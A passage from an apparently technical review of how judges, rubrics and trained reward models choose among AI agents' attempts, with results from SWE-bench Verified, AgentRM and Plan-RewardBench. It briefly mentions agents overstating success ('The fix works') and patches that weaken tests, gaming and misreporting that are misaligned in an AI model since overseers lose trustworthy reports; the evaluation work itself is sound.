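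No replication of the ARCANE comparison seems to have appeared by October 2026, but other studies have used most of the components one would need. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), two judges score the same N answers with a rubric intended only for selection, and a separate model then marks each judge's choice criterion by criterion. Removing the rubric from one judge would turn this into the missing comparison of selection with and without a rubric. In the GDPval set-up of *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), the judge sees the rubric but the worker does not. The judge compares the worker's output with an expert's without knowing which is which, and three judge models agreed with one another on 72.3–77.2% of these comparisons. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) scores 201 GDPval tasks with the benchmark's official rubrics, which a replication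 could use instead of the ones that Masters and colleagues commissioned.

Such a study need not be very large. Once every draft has a grade, the expected score of a random pick is the mean of the eight grades, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect the comparison. If σ is 0.08, the gain of a weak ranker has a standard error of about 0.012 over 44 tasks and 0.006 over 201. A ranker with ρ = 0.3 would gain about 0.034, which would be detectable with either number of tasks. Expert grading is the main expense, but experts would have to compare two drafts only when the rankers disagree. For the 44 unguided sets, that is at most 44 pairs, which would take somewhat more than 44 hours at the pace of GDPval's graders.

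## Choosing code patches with and without a rubric

ARCANE measured a rubric's effects on the work and on the choice together. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice alone. Two open models wrote 16 patches for each of 500 programming problems without seeing a rubric, and several selectors then chose from the same 16. A judge with no rubric beat a random pick by 14.5 percentage points for one model and 10.6 for the other. A good rubric added another 3.5 to 4 points, but the same judge chose worse with a poor rubric than with none.

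### Sixteen patches and five ways to choose

The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from issues that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and a copy of the code and produces a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The patch counts as resolving the issue if the hidden tests that failed before now pass and those that passed before still pass. The two workers were Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B (Qwen3-Coder below), which specialises in programming.

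Raghavendra and colleagues call their rubric-free ranker a patch classifier. GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting, reads the issue and one patch and judges whether the patch solves the problem. The criteria in its prompt are whether the assistant completed the main task, handled the edge cases and requirements, and left any errors. These would suit almost any request, so the classifier is a judge with generic criteria. It can't open the repository, and its input includes little code beyond the changed lines.

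Self-consistency, or majority voting, has to work differently for code because two correct patches seldom match line for line. The selector compares the text of each patch with the other 15 and keeps the patch with the highest average similarity.

The other three selectors start with Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploring the repository for up to 30 turns. For the first, it then writes a script of at least ten tests, and the supervisor runs every candidate against them. For the second, it writes its own patch, and GPT-5 rates from 1 to 5 how closely each candidate resembles that patch. For the third, it writes a rubric of 13 to 26 criteria, covering the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, side effects such as weakened tests, and behaviour at run time. Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and GPT-5 marks it as met or unmet.

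| Selector | Qwen3-32B: problems resolved | Recovered share | Qwen3-Coder: problems resolved | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Self-consistency | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Patch classifier (no rubric) | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to Sonnet's patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
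| Oracle | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

The classifier recovered about twice the 21% that Landesberg measured for GPT-5 on chat answers. Judging whether a patch works may be easier than judging which of several chat answers is best, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Much of the classifier's gain didn't require a judge. Self-consistency, which only compares text, gained 10.6 and 8.0 points over a random pick. The classifier, which had GPT-5 read the patches, gained only 3.9 and 2.6 points more. The rubric beat the classifier by a similar margin.

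It's more surprising that the classifier beat both the generated tests and the similarity ratings, which drew on Sonnet's study of the repository. A correct fix can get a low similarity rating if its approach differs from Sonnet's. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured the flaws of generated tests on the same benchmark. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked incorrect ones. Some tests never reproduced the bug, others crashed on the correct solution, and a few passed incorrect patches while failing correct ones.

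### When a rubric is worse than none

Besides a list of criteria, the rubric gave GPT-5 information about the repository that the classifier lacked. *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, calls direct judging "cheap but shallow" and compares it to reviewing a change from the diff and the issue title. That criticism is about missing information, which a developer could supply without writing any criteria.

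To measure the value of that information, Raghavendra and colleagues had Sonnet write rubrics from the issue alone. They also had weaker models explore the repository and write rubrics for Qwen3-Coder's patches. GPT-5 was the judge in every row below.

| What GPT-5 judges by | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Three generic questions | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Sonnet's rubric, written from the issue alone | 36.6% | 52.8% |
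| Sonnet's rubric, written after exploring the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Rubric by an open coding model, after exploring | – | about 45% |
| Rubric by Qwen3-32B, after exploring | – | about 43% |

When Sonnet wrote its rubric without access to the repository, the rubric scored 4.0 points lower on Qwen3-32B's patches, slightly below the classifier. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, it scored 1.4 points lower but was still 2.6 points above the classifier. A criterion written from the issue alone might be that the patch changes the file that generates the HTML. After searching the code, Sonnet could name the class and the file. With the vaguer criterion, GPT-5 has to guess whether the patch changed the right place, much as it does without a rubric.

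As in ARCANE, no judge received the same information without the criteria, so it's unclear how much of the lead comes from the list itself. The similarity ratings partly answer this, because they also gave GPT-5 knowledge of the repository and still did worse than the classifier. So information about the code doesn't help in every form, and a list of requirements may be a good way to provide it.

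Rubrics from the weaker writers did more damage, lowering GPT-5's result on Qwen3-Coder's patches by 5 to 7 points compared with its unguided judgment and leaving recovered shares of only about 21% and 13%. GPT-5 scores patches against the criteria it receives, so if those criteria are based on a misreading of the bug, it has little chance to correct the mistake. The human developers' fixes scored an average of 0.82 on Sonnet's rubrics but 0.67 on Qwen3-32B's, which suggests that the weaker rubrics more often contained wrong requirements.

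Invalid rubrics explain only a little of the loss. Qwen3-32B produced a valid rubric for 74.6% of problems. An invalid rubric gave all 16 patches a score of zero, presumably leaving the choice to chance. If random picks resolved 39.6% of those problems, their usual rate, then picks made with valid rubrics resolved only about 44% of the rest.

A cleaner comparison would have GPT-5 explore the repository, write the rubric and then grade the patches, so that the same model judged with and without a rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues did test GPT-5 as a rubric writer. In describing their chart, they group it with the models whose rubrics levelled off early, but they don't give its score.

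They suggest that stronger models write better rubrics partly because they write longer ones. Sonnet averaged more than 20 criteria, about twice as many as Qwen3-32B. But Gemini 3 Pro reached about 54% with much shorter rubrics, and later evidence also suggests that length is not the reason. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of rubric to measure patches rather than choose among them. Its main statistic, the per-task AUROC, is the probability that a patch that passes the tests scores higher than one that fails them on the same problem. On 44 problems from one project, rubrics averaging 10, 12 and 23 criteria all had an AUROC of about 0.75.

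The content of the criteria mattered more. Across the whole benchmark, criteria about side effects by themselves had an AUROC of 0.583, where chance is 0.5, while each of the other three groups scored 0.76 or 0.77. A patch can leave the tests and public interfaces alone without fixing anything. Side-effect criteria may help reject a harmful patch, but they do little to rank ordinary attempts.

### The strength of the rubric-free baseline

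The patch classifier may have been weaker than it needed to be. Raghavendra and colleagues describe its output as a continuous score from 0 to 1, but in their printed prompt they ask GPT-5 to answer only yes or no. If the supervisor used those answers directly, several of the 16 patches would often tie. The reported 37.1% of 500 problems is 185.5, so it must be an average of some kind, perhaps over such ties. Scores from a rubric with 20 weighted criteria tie far less often, so some of the rubric's lead could come from finer scores. A developer might also get finer scores by asking GPT-5 the same question several times and averaging the answers.

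The classifier also ran only at GPT-5's low reasoning setting. With Sonnet's rubrics, the choice of judge made little difference on Qwen3-Coder's patches. GPT-5-mini reached 52.6%, and GPT-5 reached 54.2%, 54.3% and 55.0% at low, medium and high effort. Extra reasoning may add little here because a rubric breaks the decision into small checks. It might help more without a rubric, when the judge has to work out what the patch should do.

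The comparison of trained models has a similar imbalance. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B as a patch classifier on 4,696 patches labelled by tests. They also fine-tuned it to write rubrics, using 2,000 examples of Sonnet exploring a repository and writing one. The rubric writer led to clearly better choices than the classifier. But the rubric writer could explore the repository, and GPT-5 apparently still marked the patches against its rubrics, while the classifier judged the patches on its own. The result shows that a small model can learn to write useful rubrics, but these differences make it weaker evidence that training a model to write rubrics is better than training it to classify patches.

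The classifier costs less than the rubric. Writing a rubric cost $0.245 per problem and marking each patch against it cost $0.003, so choosing among 16 patches cost $0.293. Generated tests cost $0.515 and similarity ratings $0.736. The classifier needs no rubric, so if each of its calls costs no more than marking a patch, it costs at most about $0.05 per problem. The rubric then costs roughly $6 to $7 for each additional problem resolved, which is cheap compared with a programmer's time, although the estimate leaves out the cost of producing the patches.

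A team that can afford Sonnet 4.5 might do better to submit Sonnet's own patch. Both workers were weak by the standards of 2026. With 16 attempts by Qwen3-Coder, the oracle resolved 65.6% of problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best published systems had reached 80.9% by that February. Tests of a strong supervisor choosing among a weak worker's patches provide less evidence about how well a frontier model ranks its own work.

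### Hiding the agent's reasoning

GPT-5 saw the finished patch but none of the agent's reasoning or tool results. Raghavendra and colleagues left these out to treat all selectors alike and to keep a persuasive explanation from influencing the judge. They cite Jain and colleagues, who trained a 14-billion-parameter model to predict whether a coding agent succeeded. The model's score was its probability for "yes" divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no".

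In one of Jain and colleagues' examples, the model wrongly approved a patch for the mathematics library SymPy. Within the network, attention was highest on the agent's own claims in the record, including a checklist of supposedly completed steps and the sentence "Great! The fix works." Attention is only a rough guide to what determines a model's answer, but the example shows how a model could mistake an agent's confidence for evidence that a patch works.

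Jain and colleagues then trained versions of the ranker on different inputs and had each choose from 26 attempts per problem.

| What the ranker reads | Correct yes-or-no verdicts | Problems resolved, best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

Removing the thoughts lowered the score by 1.4 points, and removing the rest of the trajectory lowered it by another 3.8. So the agent's actions and their results contained evidence that the patch doesn't show, such as the output of a test it had run. These figures support hiding the thoughts but keeping the tool results when a supervisor is worried about misleading explanations. Showing only the patch made the comparison in *Agentic Rubrics* fairer, but it may have lowered the classifier's score.

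The gain from choosing among patches also depends heavily on the ranker. A single attempt by Jain and colleagues' worker resolved 34.4% of problems, and the oracle, choosing from 26 attempts, resolved 64.4%. Their patch-only ranker recovered about 11% of the possible gain over a single attempt, compared with 41% to 50% for GPT-5 in the later experiment. Neither ranker had a rubric, and GPT-5 is a far stronger model, though the workers and the number of patches also differed.

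Better training can help a smaller judge. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) presents a judge built on a 32-billion-parameter model that classifies patches without running them. It correctly classified 72.2% of patches from four agents, a higher share than OpenAI's o3. However, a judge's accuracy on a mixed set of patches is an imperfect predictor of how well it selects among them. In Jain and colleagues' table, the last two rows differ by less than one point in accuracy but by nearly four points in problems resolved.

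### Margins of error and faulty tests

Raghavendra and colleagues report an uncertainty of about ±2.2 points for their scores, which is one standard error for 500 pass-or-fail problems. The selectors chose from the same patches, which makes the comparison between them more precise than if they had worked on separate samples. With separate samples, the difference between two scores would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, and the rubric's leads of 3.5 and 4.0 points would be barely larger than that.

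The published figures limit how large the standard error can be. Qwen3-Coder produced at least one passing patch for 328 problems. The rubric failed to pick one on 57 of these and the classifier on 77, so their results differed on at most 134 problems. The rubric's net lead of 20 problems therefore has a standard error of at most 11.5, so the lead is at least 1.7 standard errors. The same calculation gives at least 1.6 for Qwen3-32B. The true figures are probably higher, because the rubric and the classifier will have failed on some of the same problems. A good rubric probably did help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain from these results.

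Selection with the weak rubrics is worse than with the classifier by at least 1.9 standard errors with the open coding models as writers and 2.6 with Qwen3-32B. The evidence that a poor rubric harms selection is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence that a good one improves it. On either worker, the results for rubrics written from the issue alone can't reliably be distinguished from the classifier's.

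The tests that define success are another source of error. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. One set of tests imports a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. For another problem, the tests check fixes for three issues, but the description covers only one. Epoch AI earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

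These faults may distort the absolute scores more than the comparison of selectors. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because a strong model often failed them, and the Qwen models probably failed many of them on all 16 attempts. Every selector scores zero on such problems, so faulty tests lower the oracle's score without favouring any ranker. They distort the comparison only where some of the 16 patches pass.

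Memorised solutions could bias the comparison towards the rubric. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the benchmark's problems or their official fixes. It did not test Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5, but they could well have seen the same public code in training. A judge that has memorised a fix may recognise a patch that resembles it, and a model that has memorised the fix can name the right function when it writes the rubric. Gerek and colleagues looked for this effect in rubrics written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AUROC was 0.872 for passing patches written like the official fix and 0.763 for those written differently. Overly specific criteria could produce the same gap without memorisation, and the rubrics still did much better than chance on the patches written differently.

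Tests can also pass bad patches. In one problem from the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure with an inset chart caused a crash. Qwen3-32B's patch returned a box of zero size, which stopped the crash and passed the tests, but the saved figure no longer made room for the inset. The rubric required the inset to keep its position and size, so the patch lost marks. A selector that rejects this patch gets no credit in the experiment.

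On a sample of 100 problems, Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 labeled 54% of the unmet criteria substantive and 46% misplaced, for example because they demanded one particular implementation. GPT-5 had also graded the patches, so it was partly checking its own grading. The rubric's true advantage could be larger or smaller than the tests indicate. So could the classifier's, since nobody reviewed its choices in the same way.

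### What a judge misses without running the code

Neither the classifier nor the rubric judge runs the patch. To test how much this matters, Gerek and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score 7,291 patches against a rubric, without access to the repository. Fifteen systems had submitted these patches for the benchmark. The mean per-task AUROC was 0.826. The scores ranked every passing patch above every failing one in 27% of the 400 problems that had both kinds, and did no better than chance in 9%. The patches were probably easier to tell apart than 16 attempts by one worker, because the systems varied widely in strength.

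Failing patches were overrated more often than passing patches were underrated. Among patches that failed the tests, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch, while 7.8% of passing patches scored no higher than the average failing one. Best-of-N selection is especially vulnerable to overrating, because a single overrated patch can outscore every correct one in the pool.

Some of these errors were visible in the text. One patch for the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.943 although it contained a badly indented line that prevented the code from loading. A judge asked only whether the patch had any errors might have caught this, because it wouldn't be limited to the listed criteria, but Gerek and colleagues didn't test one. In another case, four patches made the same change to a default setting in the web framework Django and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored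 0.24.

Writing a new rubric changed the scores more than repeating the judgment did. The standard deviation of GPT-5.4's scores was 0.020 when it marked the same patch five times against one rubric, and 0.081 with newly written rubrics for the same problem. A supervisor that uses a single rubric therefore adds variation that a rubric-free judge avoids, and marking the patches again won't reduce it.

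Running tests catches some of the faults that reading a patch misses. Jain and colleagues kept the patches that their rubric-free ranker scored highest, then chose among them by test results, using the ranker's scores to break ties. Choosing with the ranker alone resolved about 43% of problems. Adding the project's existing tests raised this to 47.4%, and adding generated tests as well raised it to 51.0%. Existing and generated tests without the ranker reached only 43.7%. Raghavendra and colleagues similarly found that their rubrics and generated tests did better together than either did alone.

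## Reward models trained on agent trajectories

GPT-5 chose among code patches using only its general training. A team can instead train a ranker on records of agents at work, so that it learns its unwritten criteria from attempts that succeeded or failed. One such ranker, with only 8 billion parameters, raised an agent's average score on nine tasks from 52.7 to 61.5, while a judge of the same size without this training lowered it slightly. But a trained ranker can also choose worse than chance among attempts by an unfamiliar agent, and the usual accuracy measures don't always predict this.

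### Where the labels come from

The simplest label for an attempt is its outcome. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) ran agents on four collections of programming problems and labelled each trajectory by whether the tests passed. Their ranker reads the whole trajectory and gives it the same kind of yes-or-no score as Jain and colleagues' ranker. Choosing by this score raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems resolved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

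A ranker trained on agent trajectories needs many examples. With more than 20,000 training trajectories, it generally chose better as the pool of candidates grew. With fewer than 5,000, its choices could get worse as the pool grew. Shum and colleagues explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain an attempt unlike anything in the training data, which the ranker may overrate. Adding training trajectories beyond about 25,000 improved selection little.

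Outcome labels treat all successes as equal and all failures as equal. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gets finer labels by having a judge compare two attempts at the same task that had the same outcome. The judge picks the better attempt and marks the preference as slight, clear or strong. It looks for a targeted fix and a check of the result when both attempts succeeded, and for signs that the agent searched the right part of the code when both failed. The method uses these pairs to train the worker, but they would work equally well for training a ranker.

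A third source of training data is annotated failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter ranker, Scout, on them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent reached 90.2% when Scout chose among its attempts and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same pool. On SWE-bench Verified, the two scores were 78.0% and 75.8%. Most of Scout's training trajectories came from terminal tasks, which probably explains its larger lead on Terminal-Bench.

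### Why trajectories are harder to rank than chat replies

The first difficulty is that agent trajectories can be far longer than chat replies, which usually fit on a page or two. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a ranker on coding sessions with real users. Each record covered one request and the work that followed. The records averaged 38,000 tokens, and a tenth exceeded 69,000. The ranker accepts at most 64,000 tokens and drops the oldest text first, so for more than a tenth of the records it loses the beginning, which may include the user's request. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* avoids the problem by summarising each trajectory and adding a few exact counts, such as the number of commands the agent ran after its last edit.

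A failed test in the record can settle which attempt is better, but it may be one line among thousands of lines of tool output. According to *SWE-World* (2026), this noise is why rankers that go straight from a trajectory to a yes-or-no score perform poorly. Its own ranker first predicts a test report and bases the score on that. Choosing from eight attempts, it raised the share of resolved problems from 55.0% to 68.2%, while two direct rankers reached 59.4% and 59.6%. One of those two, from Jain and colleagues, has 14 billion parameters and the *SWE-World* ranker has 32 billion, so model size may explain part of the gap.

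A trajectory sometimes omits the fact that determines whether the agent succeeded. *VeriCUA* (2026) examined 33 such cases in which an agent operated desktop software. In one, the judge had to verify that the agent had disabled a presentation program's Presenter Console, but the trajectory never showed the setting. A ranker limited to trajectories could get these cases right only by luck. *VeriCUA* trains a judge to request the missing evidence from a second model that can operate the software.

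An agent can also ruin a nearly perfect attempt in its last step. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Agents via Planning* that judges often failed to penalise an unsafe final action after a run of harmless, successful ones. They also found that when a user changed the request halfway through, weak judges tended to reward the attempt that completed the original plan.

### AgentRM's labels from a search tree

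In many agent environments, the only feedback is a reward at the end. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, converted those final rewards into values for every intermediate state. They used three simulated environments: Webshop, an online shop; Alfworld, household chores described in text; and Sciworld, school science experiments. A version of Llama 3 8B first learned from expert demonstrations on a quarter of the training tasks, so that it would succeed often enough to be informative. On each of the remaining tasks, it built a tree of possible attempts by repeating four steps 40 times:

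1. Starting from the beginning of the task, move down the tree to the child state with the highest value of V(s) + c·√(log N(parent) / (1 + N(s))). V(s) is the average reward from state s so far, N counts visits, and c is 0.5. The second term favours states with few visits.
2. At the end of the branch, sample five possible next actions and merge any duplicates.
3. From each new state, play on to the end of the task once. The final reward becomes the state's first value.
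4. Pass the new values back up the branch, updating the average in every state along it.

Suppose a state with four visits and a value of 0.5 gains three child states whose attempts earn 1, 1 and 0. Its value becomes (4 × 0.5 + 2) / (4 + 3), or about 0.57.

Xia and colleagues discarded states with fewer than three visits and trained a second Llama 3 8B to predict the values of the rest, using squared error as the loss. This training didn't require anyone to compare pairs of attempts. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, each prediction is meaningful on its own, since a value of 0.8 estimates the average reward the worker would earn by continuing from that state. The method needs an environment that can restart from any point and grade the result automatically, so it doesn't help with tasks such as writing a quarterly report.

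They compared this ranker with two that take less work. The first learns only from the final rewards of complete attempts. It scores each step by β·log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), where π(a|s) and π_ref(a|s) are the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model take action a in state s, and β is a constant. The second is Llama 3 8B with no further training, which reads five attempts and picks the one that is "better and closer to solving the task".

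### Best of five on nine tasks

In the main test, Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning made five attempts at each task. Six of the nine kinds of task were new to the ranker. Scores are percentages, and most measure progress towards the goal rather than outright success.

| Task | New to the ranker | Test cases | Greedy attempt | Best of 5, AgentRM | Change | Best of 5, untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
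| Webshop | no | 200 | 57.8 | 62.4 | +4.6 | 55.6 |
| Alfworld | no | 134 | 51.1 | 67.7 | +16.6 | 59.0 |
| Sciworld | no | 90 | 48.5 | 50.1 | +1.6 | 29.3 |
| Babyai (navigation) | yes | 112 | 52.1 | 70.6 | +18.5 | 58.3 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | yes | 20 | 22.5 | 30.0 | +7.5 | 20.3 |
| Pddl (planning puzzles) | yes | 60 | 37.7 | 33.3 | −4.4 | 22.9 |
| Maze | yes | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 | +28.0 | 72.0 |
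| Tool queries | yes | 60 | 76.1 | 82.1 | +6.0 | 83.1 |
| Tool operations | yes | 40 | 41.6 | 43.9 | +2.3 | 41.9 |
| Overall | | | 52.7 | 61.5 | +8.8 | 52.1 |

The average gain, weighted by the number of test cases, was about 9.8 points on the six new tasks and 7.8 on the three familiar ones. Some of the individual figures are unreliable because they rest on few cases; 28 points on Maze corresponds to only seven mazes. The ranker trained only on final rewards scored 54.7 overall.

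The comparison with a greedy attempt probably understates the ranker's contribution. On Sciworld, the untrained judge's choices scored 19 points below the greedy attempt, which suggests that the sampled attempts were much worse than the greedy one. If so, the trained ranker had to make up most of that deficit before it could show any gain. Xia and colleagues don't report the score of a randomly picked attempt, which would have settled this.

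Untrained judges can still be useful despite that result. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) improved on a single attempt in four benchmarks without training a ranker, by comparing pairs of attempts on three written criteria. But a strong model isn't enough by itself. In *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a single attempt succeeded 22.9% of the time on 14 tasks. With ten attempts to choose from, picking from those that GPT-5.2 had judged successful gave a slightly lower success rate.

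AgentRM's ranker learned mostly from the agents' actions. Hiding the agents' thoughts lowered the overall score only from 61.5 to 61.1, and hiding the tool results lowered it to 61.2. With both hidden, only the list of actions remained, and the overall score was still 58.3, although the Maze score fell from 80 to 44. Jain and colleagues also lost little by hiding a coding agent's thoughts.

### Transfer to new tasks and workers

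Before the main test, Xia and colleagues trained either the worker or the ranker on one environment and tested it on all three. The table shows the change in score, in points.

| Training | Tested on Webshop | Tested on Alfworld | Tested on Sciworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, on Webshop | +3.6 | −34.3 | −44.4 |
| Worker, on Alfworld | −8.4 | +36.5 | −33.2 |
| Worker, on Sciworld | −42.7 | −35.1 | +20.9 |
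| Ranker, on Webshop | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| Ranker, on Alfworld | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| Ranker, on Sciworld | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

On tasks it had not trained on, the worker lost 33 points on average, while the ranker gained about 4. Three of the ranker's six transfers produced real improvements, and the other three changed the score by close to zero. The ranker trained on Alfworld did not help on other tasks, perhaps because Alfworld's training rewards record only success or failure, not partial progress.

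Best-of-N accounts for part of the ranker's robustness, because even a poor ranker returns one of the untuned worker's ordinary attempts, whereas a badly tuned worker may no longer produce a good one. The experiment therefore strongly supports training the ranker rather than the worker when future tasks are unknown, but it is weaker evidence that the ranker can judge attempts at those tasks. On most of the nine tasks, the ranker trained on all three environments beat the rankers trained on only one.

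The reward model also helped other workers, although every attempt in its training data came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Choosing the best of five attempts improved on greedy attempts by 12.6 points for Llama 3 70B, 7.2 for Qwen2.5-14B, 6.8 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 2.9 for a 1-billion-parameter one. Larger workers may have gained more because their sets of attempts contained more good ones.

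On tool queries, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 80.0 to 48.3 when the ranker chose for it, a failure these averages hide. The same ranker had helped Llama on tool queries and Qwen on every other task, so neither the task nor the worker alone would have given reason for concern. A team that changes its worker should recheck the ranker on each task.

The ranker helped little outside agent work. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its choice from five answers scored 79.1, against 81.1 for a greedy answer, and on harder mathematics and programming it gained less than a point. These small differences are at best evidence that the ranker does little harm on such tasks, since a random pick might have done just as well. Xia and colleagues take them as a sign that the ranker has acquired general reasoning ability.

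The more recent *VeriCUA* gives some further support for transfer to new tasks. It tested its judges in two environments they had not been trained on, one of mobile apps and one of websites. Its 4-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions came first and second, ahead of GPT-5.4 with worked examples in its prompt, although they also used a checking model built for each environment.

### A test of rankers on pairs of trajectories

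AgentRM's tasks grade themselves, and much agent work does not. Wang, Hu and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench to test rankers on the kinds of judgment that such work requires. It has 1,171 pairs of trajectories, each with a preferred attempt and a worse one, called a distractor, in four families:

- **Safety refusal** (51 pairs): the agent should refuse harmful requests promptly and still help with harmless ones.
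- **Tool irrelevance** (275): no available tool fits the request, so the agent should answer directly or admit the limitation.
- **Complex planning** (484): the agent has to carry out a job with several steps and constraints.
- **Error recovery** (361): a tool fails, and the agent should find out why rather than repeat the same call.

About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by various models. For another 22%, a model introduced one fault into a high-scoring attempt by changing only the agent's words. Fixed rules produced the other 8%, for instance by dropping a budget limit or inserting a pointless tool call.

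A panel of language models then scored every trajectory from 1 to 5 on a rubric for its family. Wang, Hu and colleagues paired high scorers with low ones, kept lengths and styles similar, and discarded pairs on which a second round of judging disagreed. Some of the remaining differences are slight. In one pair, a parent asks about a storm near a soccer practice in Tampa Bay, but the agent's only tools are for finding wallpapers. Both attempts wrongly offer to check the weather some other way. The distractor is worse only because it also asks which weather website the parent prefers, implying that the agent can browse the web.

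The 21 rankers tested were six ordinary reward models (called scalar here), three generative reward models, and twelve general language models prompted as judges. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Ranker | Type | Planning (hard, several turns) | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Tool irrelevance | Average of seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
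| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | scalar | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| RRM-32B | generative | 62.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 66.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | judge | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 | judge | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |

The best models of each type have similar average scores. An average over the seven test sets has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so Qwen-Plus's lead over the best scalar model means little. The types differ more in which tasks they judge well. Scalar models stayed near chance on safety but did as well as any judge on error recovery, where an error message in the record makes the fault explicit. Size helped, but not consistently, and a scalar model with 27 billion parameters averaged only 52.8%, well below one with 7 billion. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a test of models that score the steps of tool-using agents, likewise found that scale and general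 ability help but can't replace specialised training.

Two features of the benchmark complicate the comparison. The judges' prompts appear to vary by family, so the judges may have had criteria that the scalar models lacked. The labels also come from language models. Two people who reviewed 291 of the pairs agreed well with each other (Cohen's κ of 0.71 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but those figures don't measure their agreement with the labels.

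Accuracy fell with length. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens, but several rankers dropped below chance above 32,000. The judges declined most steeply, probably because they read two trajectories in one prompt. The drop above 32,000 must come from few cases, since the longest single input in the benchmark has under 30,000 tokens. When length is measured in turns instead, the judges did better than the scalar models on long trajectories, averaging 65.8% against 52.0% on those with more than 30 turns. Even the hardest planning pairs average about 6,500 tokens per attempt, a sixth of the average record in the coding sessions of Wang, Chen and colleagues, so Plan-RewardBench may overstate how well rankers do on long jobs.

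### Whether accuracy predicts better choices

Wang, Hu and colleagues checked the benchmark against actual selection by having five of the rankers choose among four attempts by a Qwen3-32B agent on BFCL v4, an automatically scored function-calling benchmark. A random pick scored 49.32 and the oracle 61.47. The last column uses Lee and colleagues' formula to convert pairwise accuracy into a recovered share.

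| Ranker | Accuracy on Plan-RewardBench | BFCL score, best of 4 | Recovered share | Share predicted from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0% | 55.14 | 48% | 59% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 54.19 | 40% | 56% |
| RRM-32B | 66.5% | 52.35 | 25% | 49% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 66.5% | 52.13 | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.7% | 49.41 | 1% | 2% |

Accuracy predicted the order of the gains almost perfectly but not their size, since two rankers achieved only about half the gain the formula implies. A 3.5-point difference in accuracy went with a doubling of the gain, more than accuracy alone should produce. The two best rankers, both Qwen models, were choosing among a Qwen agent's attempts, so familiarity may have helped them. Scores for GPT-5 and the 70-billion-parameter scalar model would have made a better test, because both are about as accurate as Qwen-Max but have very different strengths.

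In AgentRM, Xia and colleagues measured how often their ranker and the untrained judge could tell which of two intermediate states was closer to the goal, on the six tasks new to the ranker. On five of the six tasks, the more accurate of the two also made better choices from five attempts. On Pddl, the judge was more accurate, 70.7% to 65.4%, but its choices scored 10 points lower than the ranker's.

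Rankers with similar selection results can also differ in accuracy. Shum and colleagues had two rankers that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, yet their AUCs (here, the AUROC over all problems together) differed by 0.095. Best-of-N depends only on which attempt is ranked first, while the AUC counts every pair. A benchmark can therefore rule out rankers that are no better than guessing, but to choose between two decent ones, a team has to test them on its own worker's attempts.

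### A critic trained on what users kept

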